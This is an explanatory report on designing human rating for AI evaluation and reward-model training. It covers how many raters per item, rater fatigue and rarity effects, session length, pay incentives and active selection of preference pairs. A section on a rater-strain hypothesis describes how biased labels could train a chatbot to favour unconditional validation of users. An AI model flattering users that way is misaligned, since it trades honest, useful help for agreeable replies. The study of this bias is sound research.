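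In this example, a contested rule has standard deviations of 20 for items, 10 for raters and 20 for the residual, while a clear rule has 20, 2 and 10 respectively. Each plan below uses 1,000 judgements.

| Plan | Standard error, contested rule | Standard error, clear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, all judged by the same 5 raters | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 50 items, all judged by the same 20 raters | 3.7 | 2.9 |
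| 200 items, each judged by 5 of 20 raters | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 items, each judged by 1 of 20 raters | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Increasing the panel from 5 raters per item to 20 improves the result for the contested rule, even though the test shrinks from 200 items to 50. The same change makes the result worse for the clear rule, because the raters hardly differ and adding more of them doesn't make up for losing 150 items.

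The last three plans all employ 20 people for 50 judgements each, but the standard error on the contested rule falls from 3.7 to 2.4 when those people judge different items. A developer who wants to estimate an average should therefore hire many raters and give each of them different responses. However, every new rater has to learn the instructions, and if each item gets only one verdict, the developer can't tell a bad response from a harsh rater. A pilot in which everyone judges the same items gives estimates of all three variances.

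A developer with only a few raters can trust a comparison of two systems more than an absolute score for one. If the same raters score both systems, a harsh rater lowers both averages by about the same amount, so most of the harshness cancels out of the difference. Bias that affects one system more than the other does not cancel, such as a rater's dislike of long answers when one system writes longer ones.

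### Three to five raters

Researchers who test AI systems commonly collect three to five ratings per item and keep the most common one. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. It traces the practice of using three to five ratings to a 2008 paper by Rion Snow and others, which was about labels for training machine-learning systems rather than testing them.

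The habit isn't especially suited to training either. As the reward-model calculation showed, collecting one label each on more pairs usually beats taking the majority of three labels on fewer pairs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 paper that reached a similar conclusion about training data. In a test, the best K depends on what the developer wants to know about each item.

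### Matching the majority or the full spread of opinion

Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic and 40% don't. One automatic moderator predicts that split exactly, and another predicts 90% to 10%. Both match the majority verdict, so a metric based on majorities scores them equally. Total variation, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares, gives the first moderator 0 and the second 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.6. To see that difference, a developer needs enough raters on the comment to measure the split.

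Pandita and colleagues built a simulator to study both kinds of metric:

1. For each imaginary item, it draws the shares of people who would give each verdict, from a distribution fitted to a real dataset.
2. It draws K human verdicts from those shares, and K verdicts for system A from the same shares, so A is as good as a system can be.
3. It blends the shares with random noise and draws K verdicts for system B, which is therefore worse.
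4. It scores both systems against the human verdicts, repeats the process 1,000 times, and compares the results with runs in which A and B are equally good.

The team used five datasets: social media comments rated for toxicity, chatbot conversations rated for safety, text rated for offensiveness by people from 21 countries, and two sets of answers about job-related tweets. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 judgements and K from 1 to 500. The table gives the smallest budget that reached a p-value of 0.05 when B's shares were 30% noise. (A p-value of 0.05 means that equally good systems would produce so large a difference 5% of the time.)

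| Dataset | Matching the majority | Matching the full spread (total variation) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 judgements, K = 1 | 1,000 judgements, K = 120 |
| DICES (conversation safety) | 1,000, K = 1 | 500, K = 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2,500, K = 2 | 1,000, K = 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250, K = 1 | 250, K = 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500, K = 100 | 250, K = 240 |

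On every dataset, 1,000 judgements or fewer were enough for at least one metric, usually with more than 10 raters per item. For matching the majority answer, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. The fifth dataset had 12 possible answers, and with that many options the most common answer among three people is probably often decided by chance.

More raters can make the majority metric less useful because they help the worse system too. As K rises, both systems' most common verdicts settle on the popular answer, and B catches up with A. In one set of simulated tests with 2,500 judgements, A scored higher in 86% of runs at K = 1, in 65% at K = 10 and in 41% at K = 100. (With only 25 items left at K = 100, many of the other runs were probably ties.)

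*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), by two members of the team, concludes that developers often need more than 10 raters per item. Following the table literally, though, would mean testing on very few items. Five hundred judgements at K = 80 cover 6 conversations, and 250 at K = 240 cover a single tweet. That works in the simulator because B is slightly wrong on every item. A real system's weakness may affect only some prompts, and if it affects 2% of them, a test with 8 items has only a 15% chance of including an affected prompt.

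Whether a large K is better also depends on the statistic. On the toxicity, DICES and D3code data, p-values were lowest at K between 80 and 140, but with the same budgets, confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest at K between 5 and 7. Extra raters widened the measured gap between the systems, which lowered the p-value, but they also made the size of the gap less certain. So a developer who wants to know how much better one system is should use far fewer raters per item than one who only wants to know which is better.

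### Graded scores and close systems

Homan and colleagues had earlier used a similar simulator for graded scores, with seven datasets. Their main metric was the average gap between a system's mean score for an item and the human raters' mean score. They found that 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few, and that a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or at least 25,000 ratings in total, which is more than most test sets contain.

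Adding raters per item can make a small difference between systems easier to detect, even with fewer items. Suppose individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 around an item's true average. System A has the right average, and system B is off by 0.05 on every item. With 5 raters per item (K = 5), chance alone produces a typical gap (root mean square) of 0.126 between A's mean and the raters' mean, and B's error raises the gap to 0.136, or 8% more. With K = 100, the typical gap is 0.028 for A and 0.057 for B, about twice as large. A budget of 2,500 ratings covers 500 items at K = 5 or 25 items at K = 100, and B's error is easier to detect with the 25 items.

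The budget also grows quickly as the systems get closer. Homan and colleagues shifted B's average on each item by a random amount up to a chosen maximum:

| Maximum shift | Toxicity | Tweets on politics and Covid-19 | Tweets on Brexit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 judgements | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Not reached |

Halving the difference between the two systems multiplied the number of ratings needed by between 4 and 10, and the dataset affected that number as much as the difference did. A small number of ratings therefore can't reliably distinguish two nearly equal systems, however the ratings are divided between more items and more raters per item.

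Their advice is less certain for the metric that counts how often A came closer to the raters than B did. They recommend more items and fewer raters per item for this metric, but at the middle difference, their tables show that 100 raters per item works best on six of the seven datasets.

### When the same people judge many items

Both simulators treat every verdict as if it came from a different person. A real rater judges dozens or hundreds of items and brings the same habits to all of them, so ignoring who gave which verdict makes a result look more certain than it is.

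If five raters all judge the same 200 items under the contested rule, a developer might average the five scores for each item and calculate a standard error of 1.5 from how much those 200 averages vary. The correct figure is 4.7. If the five raters happen to be harsh, they lower all 200 averages together, which doesn't change the differences between items. The developer's 95% interval would contain the true average less than half of the time.

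Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with real verdicts in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They needed data that identified the raters, and DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is unusually good for this because 123 people each judged all 350 conversations. They sampled these verdicts both by drawing new raters for each conversation and by drawing one set of raters for all conversations. They altered 30% of system B's verdicts at random.

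When the same raters judged every conversation, the smallest budget tested that was enough to show that A matched the majority verdict better was 5,000 judgements, or 125 conversations at K = 40. The same budget was needed assuming new raters for each conversation, but the p-value was 0.019 instead of 0.045. The difference between using the same raters and new ones was larger when the systems were closer. With 20% of verdicts altered, 25,000 judgements were enough assuming new raters, but even 50,000 were not enough with the same raters.

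In their toxicity data, which have a more common structure, each small group of raters judged a batch of 20 comments. Taking the batches into account raised the number of judgements needed from 500 to 2,500 when systems were scored on matching the majority verdict, and from 500 to 1,000 when they were scored on the average difference between their spread of verdicts and the human raters' spread.

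The follow-up's K = 40 appears to reverse the earlier simulator's recommendation of K = 1 for matching the majority on DICES. Tracking raters can't fully explain the change, since K = 40 was also best when each conversation got new raters. The follow-up also reused actual verdicts instead of drawing from a fitted formula, and it added noise differently, so either change could be responsible. On the toxicity data, K = 1 remained best, but that may be an artefact of having only about five raters per comment, because drawing 40 verdicts from five people mostly repeats the same ones. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its results began to resemble those for toxicity.

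#### Correcting for harsh raters

A developer can also estimate each rater's harshness and remove it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, recommend a method from educational testing called the many-facet Rasch model, and apply it to OpenAI's summarisation data. For a yes-or-no verdict, its simplest form is

$$P(\text{rater passes the response})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(q-s)}}$$

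where $q$ is the quality of the response and $s$ is the severity of the rater. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a rater in place of the second response. If $q$ is 1, a lenient rater with a severity of −1 passes the response 88% of the time, and a harsh one with a severity of 1 passes it 50% of the time. Versions for longer scales can also reveal centrality, the habit of staying near the middle of the scale.

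Raters must judge some of the same items, or be linked through other raters who do. Otherwise, the model can't distinguish a harsh rater from a batch of bad items. DICES doesn't have this problem because every rater rated every conversation, and other researchers have used 36,400 of its safety ratings to compare the model with conventional measures of reliability. The correction makes raters comparable with each other, but the average severity of the group still depends on whom the developer hired.

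### Who the raters are

Dividing $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ by $R$ assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people whose opinion matters. Hiring 1,000 more people from one country gives a better estimate of that country's opinion, but doesn't correct for how that opinion differs from the rest of the world's. This matters for safety ratings because views of what is safe vary considerably between individuals and between demographic groups, as *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (2025) emphasises.

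*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a different task, deciding whether a language model can replace a human rater. The test draws three human verdicts for each item, swaps one for the model's verdict, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a small margin. On DICES, four models passed when the human verdicts came from the whole pool of raters. The raters belong to 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race, and only one of the four models passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, which the pooled test did not show. Testing a group on its own requires at least three verdicts per item from that group, so K grows with the number of separate groups.

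For the pooled test, Omar and colleagues found that panels of three were the most efficient and that about 100 items were often enough. In simulations, a model better than the human raters passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. A model worse than the raters passed less than 5% of the time. The basic simulation drew each panel's three verdicts from six per item, so the 88% figure reflects 600 human judgements rather than 300. The test needed more items when fewer verdicts were available per item or when raters had only two verdicts to choose from.

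Across 20 real datasets, models that passed the test with 300 items typically needed about 111 to pass. The test also requires some agreement among the humans. A model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, which DICES only just reaches.

### Why the recommendations differ

Omar and colleagues recommend three raters per item, and Homan and colleagues recommend 25 or more. The recommendations are compatible because they are for different purposes. Three raters per item can show whether a model shares the raters' general view, since the evidence accumulates over 100 items. But three verdicts can only split 3 to 0 or 2 to 1, so they can't show whether opinion on one item divides 60 to 40 or 90 to 10.

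If 95% of people would give the same verdict on a response, a second rater adds little information, and the money is better spent on rating another response. When people are almost evenly divided, one rater's verdict is close to random, and even a majority of five is unreliable. For example, if 55% of people would call a response unsafe, a majority of five raters will do so only 59% of the time. A majority of 101 would do so about 84% of the time, but a developer should first ask whether a majority verdict is meaningful when people are so divided.

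All the large-K recommendations come from simulated differences between systems, in which system A is always ideal and system B always has random noise added. Real systems, however, often fail on particular topics or share mistakes. Pandita and colleagues didn't validate the results of *Forest vs Tree* on newly collected ratings because their laboratory couldn't afford to. Few public datasets have many identified raters per item, and the job tweets had only five raters each, so results for K = 240 on those data rely entirely on the fitted formula.

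The simulations also mostly compare systems that label existing text, so one set of human verdicts serves both. When raters judge what two chatbots wrote, each chatbot's responses need their own verdicts, which doubles the number needed. A budget that gives an average p-value of 0.05 has a power of roughly 75% if the scores follow a bell curve, slightly below the usual 80%.

Korn and Welty have published the simulator, so a developer can fit it to pilot data instead of relying on results for toxicity or tweets. The table below gives starting points. The minimum numbers of items are meant to cover enough kinds of prompt, which the simulators don't model.

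| Purpose | Items and raters per item | Choice of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Train a reward model | As many pairs as possible, one label each | Many people, none supplying a large share of the labels |
| Estimate a failure rate under a clear rule | As many items as possible, one judgement each, with experts reviewing every flag | A small trained group is enough if a pilot shows that they rarely differ |
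| Estimate an average score under a contested rule | 1 to 3 per item, with some overlap between raters | Dozens of people who resemble the eventual users, each judging different items |
| Compare two systems by average score or majority verdict | 1 to 3 per item under a clear rule; try larger K in a pilot if many items divide people evenly | The same people for both systems |
| Compare how well two systems match the full spread of opinion | At least 10 per item on 100 or more items; up to 100 per item if the systems are close | A large pool, with every verdict linked to its rater |
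| Report results for separate groups | At least 3 per item from each group | Recruited separately from each group |
| Decide whether a model can replace a human rater | At least 3 per item, and preferably 6, on 100 to 200 items | Typical members of the current pool, with an alpha of at least 0.2 |

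## How fatigue changes judgements, and how to limit it

The calculations so far treat each rater's error rate as fixed. But a rater who has already read 60 long conversations that day may judge the next one less carefully than the first, and the developer pays the same for both ratings. Fatigue is a decline in the accuracy, care or consistency of a rater's judgements as they work.

People often use "fatigue" to describe four different problems. Raters' attention lapses over a session. They miss failures because failures are rare, which can happen even when they are alert. They fall back on shortcuts, such as picking the first answer or the longer one. Harmful content also distresses them. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a break may restore attention but won't make failures more common.

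Most of the evidence on fatigue comes from laboratory tasks, medical images and the labelling of short texts, and very little comes from people rating AI outputs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the direct evidence from preference ranking as limited. There seems to be no published experiment on how the accuracy of preference labels changes with time on task. The figures below can therefore help a developer decide what to measure, but they are less reliable for predicting the results.

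### Lapses of attention

Laboratory research on the problem goes back to 1948, when Mackworth found that people watching for brief signals detected fewer of them as time went on. This decline is usually called the vigilance decrement, which is also the title of Klein and Feltmate's (2025) review of the work since then.

According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of the loss in the first 15, and it comes earlier in difficult tasks. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites an experiment in which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes of monotonous work. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation an open problem. According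 to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, some researchers think that watchers mostly become more cautious about reporting a signal, rather than less able to see one.

These numbers may not apply to raters. In a vigilance experiment the signal vanishes, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where the image stays up until the expert moves on. A chatbot's response also stays on the screen, so a rater whose mind has wandered can reread it.

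Two studies looked at work closer to a rater's, but neither measured accuracy over a session. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people labelling conversations in a laboratory began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared 60 pairs of stories, each about 500 words long, on six qualities. The researchers logged the time spent on each pair to watch for fatigue. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for one rater to 418 for another, or roughly two to seven hours for the whole job. They kept the data of one unusually fast rater, a professional reader, partly because that person's pace stayed steady. A steady pace is weak evidence against fatigue, since a tired person can also skim steadily.

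### Missing failures because they are rare

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how the rarity of cancer affects radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

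The comparison is confounded because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them do worse in the laboratory, since people ought to try harder when the patients seem real. The radiologists also did better in the laboratory even though that session lasted about three hours, which is long enough to be tiring.

If raters of AI outputs behaved the same way, their sensitivity would be 88% when measured on a batch where half the responses were failures, but only 70% in their actual rating work. A zero-failure test for a rate of 0.1% would then need about 4,300 responses instead of the planned 3,400.

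More raters per item may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person misses a target more than half of the time, most of the group will usually miss it. In milder conditions, such as when 25% of the cells were cancerous, voting reduced errors.

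When targets are rare, people mainly want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Rarity raised people's threshold for reporting a target by about 1.8 standard deviations but didn't reliably change their ability to tell targets from everything else. The 1.8 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, give a different explanation, based on 60 people who searched for common or rare targets. If they are right, the effects of boredom and rarity partly overlap.

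Raters checking text might instead become too strict, which would produce false alarms rather than misses. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments without feedback in which people stretched a category to cover milder cases as it became rarer. A rater looking for financial advice who hasn't seen any for two hours might start to flag a remark that index funds are popular. Rule checks are classification tasks, and raters often get no feedback on them, so this shift seems at least as plausible as the radiologists' pattern.

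### Shortcuts

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of text labelling over time. Over about ten weeks, three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, measured by a version of kappa that treats all labels as equally likely by chance. With five labels, that is a fall in raw agreement from about 94% to 68%.

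Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that the students had begun to label tweets without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three students. This is only weak evidence, because tweets in random order with the dataset's overall mix of labels would give runs of about 1.6 anyway, and a batch with more neutral tweets would give longer ones.

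Timing predicted agreement better than any other factor in the study. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets labelled more than a day apart. But the students also spread the later batches over many days, around coursework deadlines, so the data can't separate the effect of the time gap from that of fatigue or lost interest. The labelling tool hid the students' answers from each other, but those who labelled the same tweet within a minute may have been in the same room, and talking could account for some of the 0.98.

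There seems to be no experiment on whether tired raters favour the first answer or the longer one more than rested raters do. The two biases need different treatment. Suppose two systems are equally good, and a rater picks the first response without reading in 20% of comparisons. If system A always comes first, it wins 60% of the time. If the order is random, it wins 50%, and the habit only adds noise. Random order doesn't remove a preference for longer answers, because changing a response's position doesn't change its length.

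### Distress and the rater-state hypothesis

The public evidence on distress comes mostly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise reports of repeated exposure to violence and abuse, high daily volumes, little mental-health support and insecure contracts. These reports are evidence of strain on workers, which is reason enough to limit their exposure, but they don't establish that strain changes the labels people give.

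Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to favour replies that give immediate, unconditional validation and little practical advice. Suppose a user writes that they can't cope since their father died. One reply offers two sentences of sympathy and then suggests a bereavement group, while another only sympathises, at length. If the hypothesis is right, strained raters would come to favour replies like the second. The strain could come from the conversations they are comparing, or from earlier safety labelling for the same vendor.

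If strain makes raters favour sympathetic replies, averaging would not remove the effect, because the shift is always in the same direction, unlike random slips. If a fraction $f$ of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing the sympathetic reply by $\delta$, that reply's overall share of wins rises by $f\delta$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use 20% for $f$ and 15 percentage points for $\delta$ as an illustration, which gives a rise of 3 points and turns a 50–50 split into 53–47.

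With 1,000 independent labels, the margin of error is 3.1 points, so the developer might not notice the bias. With 100,000 labels, the margin falls to 0.3 points, but the estimate is still biased. Checking agreement doesn't help, because two raters would agree on this pair 50.2% of the time instead of 50%. A held-out test set doesn't help either if the same raters labelled it.

Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of content may also make correlated judgements. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. By the design-effect formula, their labels are as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. This correlation widens the margin of error, but the 3 points would be there even if every rater worked alone.

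Training can then enlarge the shift. A reward model that fits the 53–47 split exactly scores the sympathetic reply 0.12 higher than the other. Idealised reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of writing the sympathetic reply rather than the other by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of 3.3.

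All of this rests on assumed values, and the paper has no results. It proposes an audit that would give a model 200 prompts, a quarter of them about trauma and a quarter about loneliness, and measure how quickly and strongly the replies validate the user. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. But GPT-4o, not people, judged the newly generated comparisons in that model's preference training, so the pilot can test the audit method but not the hypothesis, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. Even a positive result from another model would have other possible explanations, such as the company wanting its chatbot to be warm.

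Records from the raters would be much more informative. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validation should grow with exposure to distressing content. The hypothesis would be weaker if choices stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions. An experiment would be better still, with a developer randomly assigning raters to an hour of distressing or neutral material and then giving everyone the same comparisons. If strain shifts choices by 15 percentage points, about 170 independent judgements per group would give 80% power. Detecting a 3-point shift would take about 4,400 per group. The real numbers would be somewhat larger because each rater would supply several judgements. The study would also need ethical review because it could harm the raters.

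### How long a session should last

Lengthening rating sessions saves money on starting up but wastes more on tired judgements. A developer who knew how quickly errors rise during a session could calculate the best length, but published values for this rate are hard to find. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, found none to use when simulating tired labellers, and so assumed a loss of 2% or 4% of accuracy for each step of fatigue.

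Every input in this example is likewise an assumption:

- A session begins with 15 paid minutes of logging in, rereading the instructions and practising.
- The rater then makes 20 comparisons an hour.
- The error rate starts at 16% and rises by 5 percentage points an hour.
- A long break restores the rater completely, but the next session needs another 15-minute start.

There is some evidence for the start-up time. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) notes that labelling times drop early in a session and treats each person's first 25 tweets as a warm-up.

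By the $2a-1$ rule, a label with error rate $e$ is worth $(1-2e)^2$ of a perfect one. If the rater works for $T$ hours after a start-up of $s$ hours, at $r$ judgements an hour, the value per paid hour is

$$\frac{r\int_0^T \left(1-2e(t)\right)^2 dt}{s+T}$$

| Rating time | Error rate at the end | Judgements | Equivalent perfect labels | Per paid hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 18.5% | 10 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
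| 1 hour | 21% | 20 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 2 hours | 26% | 40 | 13.6 | 6.0 |
| 4 hours | 36% | 80 | 19.5 | 4.6 |

A session yields the most per minute, counting start-up time, when it has about 70 minutes of rating. Later judgements add less than the session's average, so they lower it. In a four-hour session, the last 40 judgements add less than half as much as the first 40.

The exact session length matters little, since anything from 45 to 105 minutes comes within about 3% of the best value. The assumptions about fatigue and start-up time matter more. The best length falls to about 46 minutes if errors rise by 10 points an hour, and grows to about 100 minutes if they rise by 2.5. Cutting the start-up to 5 minutes shortens the best session to about 42 minutes and makes every hour more productive, so a quicker start helps at any rate of fatigue.

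The calculation covers random errors in comparisons, but not shifts in judgement that raters share. When raters check whether a response breaks a rule, the developer should track sensitivity and specificity instead.

### What helps, and what it costs

| Measure | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Idle time and another start-up | Raters who earn a fee per item skip them |
| Task rotation | Training in more than one task | Strain from harmful content may carry over into the next task |
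| Daily caps | More raters to recruit and train | Raters carry on working for someone else |
| Randomised order | Almost nothing | A preference for long answers survives it |
| Seeded failures | One judgement each, and the work of writing them | Raters get better only at finding the kinds they have seen |
| Check items | One judgement each, and an expert's answer | Raters recognise them and take care only there |
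| Repeated items | One judgement each | Raters remember their answers, and a steady bias looks like consistency |
| Response-time monitoring | Almost nothing | It flags fast readers and misses slow, inattentive ones |

None of the labelling studies above tested breaks or daily caps, so the case for them is inferred from the vigilance research. Rotating raters away from harmful material probably spares them some strain. But if Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that strain carries over, it could affect the judgements of raters who move straight to preference comparisons, and therefore the reward model's training data.

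**Randomisation** should cover the order of items as well as the position of the two responses. Suppose two systems both fail 5% of the time, and raters catch 80% of failures in the morning and 64% in the afternoon. If they check all of system A's responses in the morning and all of system B's in the afternoon, A appears to fail 4.0% of the time and B 3.2%. Giving each rater a separately shuffled list removes this difference and keeps the same items from coming last for everyone.

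**Seeded failures** have the best experimental support, though most of it comes from visual search. Airport software already inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, tells screeners when they have found one, and keeps a score for each person. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding 50 known targets, with feedback, to 150 ordinary trials raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In a related experiment, the added targets were all of one kind, and students got no better at finding the other kind. A developer who seeds only financial advice therefore shouldn't expect raters to get better at spotting medical advice.

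Those 50 trials also made the job a third longer, but increased the number of targets found by only 11%. If there are plenty of new responses, raters would find more failures by checking 50 of those instead. Seeding makes more sense when the set of responses is fixed, or when the developer needs to know the raters' sensitivity anyway.

A developer who already uses check items can change their mix at almost no extra cost. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. They kept cancerous cells at 20% of the unlabelled images and varied their share among the check images, which came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the check images showed them than when only 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses and let the researchers correct the remaining bias afterwards. Feedback can increase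 misses when targets appear at their natural rate. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, telling people after every trial whether they were right was associated with a larger shift towards missing rare targets, probably because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts to stop people missing rare targets, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. Inserting many test cases also changes the sensitivity they are used to measure. Inserting one in a hundred, as in the mammography study, probably disturbs raters very little.

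Check items and repeated items can reveal a decline, but only slowly. To detect a fall in accuracy from 84% to 74% with 80% power, a developer needs about 260 check judgements from early in sessions and 260 from late in them. A rater who sees two early and two late check items per session would need 130 sessions. Twenty raters would need only seven sessions each, which is soon enough to adjust the session length, but their pooled results wouldn't show which raters are tiring. The developer can also continue the repeat test from the pilot during the main job. Repeating an early comparison near the end of a session, with the responses swapped, tests for both drift and a position habit, but the developer needs some repeats in the original order to distinguish the two.

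**Response times** are a poor measure of care, though they cost nothing to collect. The Setswana students sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Most of the speed-up came while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their pace had levelled off. They had spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they didn't. A time log is still useful for catching impossibly fast judgements, such as a verdict on a thousand words after ten seconds.

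The way raters are paid can undo most of these measures. At a dollar per comparison, a rater who spends three minutes on each earns $20 an hour, and one who spends a minute earns $60. Unless check items affect earnings, the careful rater earns less. An hourly wage removes the incentive to rush, though a manager's target of 40 comparisons an hour can bring it back. Another option is a bonus for correct answers on hidden check items. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. The bonus also has to penalise false alarms, or raters will earn the most by flagging everything.

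## Needing fewer human judgements

Breaks, check items and shorter sessions all make each useful judgement more expensive, so developers also look for ways to use fewer. They can choose the pairs most worth rating, or give some of the labelling to a model judge, a language model that gives verdicts in place of people. In an evaluation, they can use a few human judgements to correct many verdicts from a model judge.

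### Choosing which pairs to label

A human judgement that the reward model could already predict improves it very little, so active learning uses the partly trained model to help choose the next pairs to label. Developers usually estimate the model's uncertainty by training several small scoring networks on top of the same language model. If the networks give a response similar scores, the reward model has probably learned from enough responses like it, but if their scores are far apart, another label should help.

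Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a pipeline on this idea:

1. Thirty open language models each answer a prompt.
2. The scoring networks rate all thirty responses. The average is the score, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty.
3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty.
4. A judge decides which of the two is better.
5. The networks train on every comparison so far, and the pipeline moves on to the next batch of prompts.

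The selection rule matters most. Suppose the networks score two responses at 2.0 and 0.0, each give or take 0.2, and two others at 0.2 and 0.0, each give or take 0.8. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the higher-scoring response has an 83% to 92% chance of winning in the first pair and a 20% to 86% chance in the second. A rule that selects for uncertainty picks the second pair, because its range is much wider. DeltaUCB, a rule that Melikidze and colleagues propose, selects pairs in which one response could be far better than the other, so it picks the first, because 92% is higher than 86%. Their other rule, DRTS, also favours wide gaps but adds some randomness to the choice.

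They used the resulting comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to train a language model without one. The table gives the benchmark gains in percentage points.

| How the pair was chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| A large Qwen model's response against a tiny one's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

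Differences below 0.8 points for the language model or 2 points for the reward model could be due to chance. Choosing by uncertainty alone was therefore no better than choosing at random for the reward model, and it was worse for the language model. Melikidze and colleagues think comparisons with a wide gap in quality give a cleaner signal than ambiguous ones.

With these selection rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons trained a better language model than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match training on the full dataset. A developer buying labels for a reward model should plan on a reduction of about a third, rather than the five-sixths or more that the language-model result suggests.

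Even that third is uncertain, because no person labelled any of these pairs. A large language model scored each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average counted as better. The method might help human raters more, since they make fewer mistakes when the gap is wide. But their labels might also be unnecessary when the better response is obvious. In the last row of the table, the pipeline used no labels and assumed that the large model had written the better response. This produced the best language model but the worst reward model, perhaps because a reward model needs more variety in its training data than two models can provide.

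Active selection has drawbacks. The pipeline generates thirty responses for every pair that raters label, and raters may have to wait while the networks retrain between batches. High uncertainty can mean that people disagree about a pair, in which case one more label won't settle it. Since the chosen pairs are not a random sample, the developer still needs a separate random set to measure agreement or plot a learning curve.

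### Labels made by models

Liu and colleagues used human labels as the standard for Skywork-Reward-V2 but had language models do most of the labelling. Over eight rounds, people labelled "gold" pairs, which tested the reward model, and language models labelled a "silver" set, which trained it. After each round, a program searched for unlabelled pairs similar to the gold ones, favouring those the reward model got wrong or judged with low confidence. It retrieved up to eight for each wrong answer, four for a right answer given with 60% confidence, and one for a right answer given with 90%. The language models then labelled these new pairs, with similar gold pairs provided as examples.

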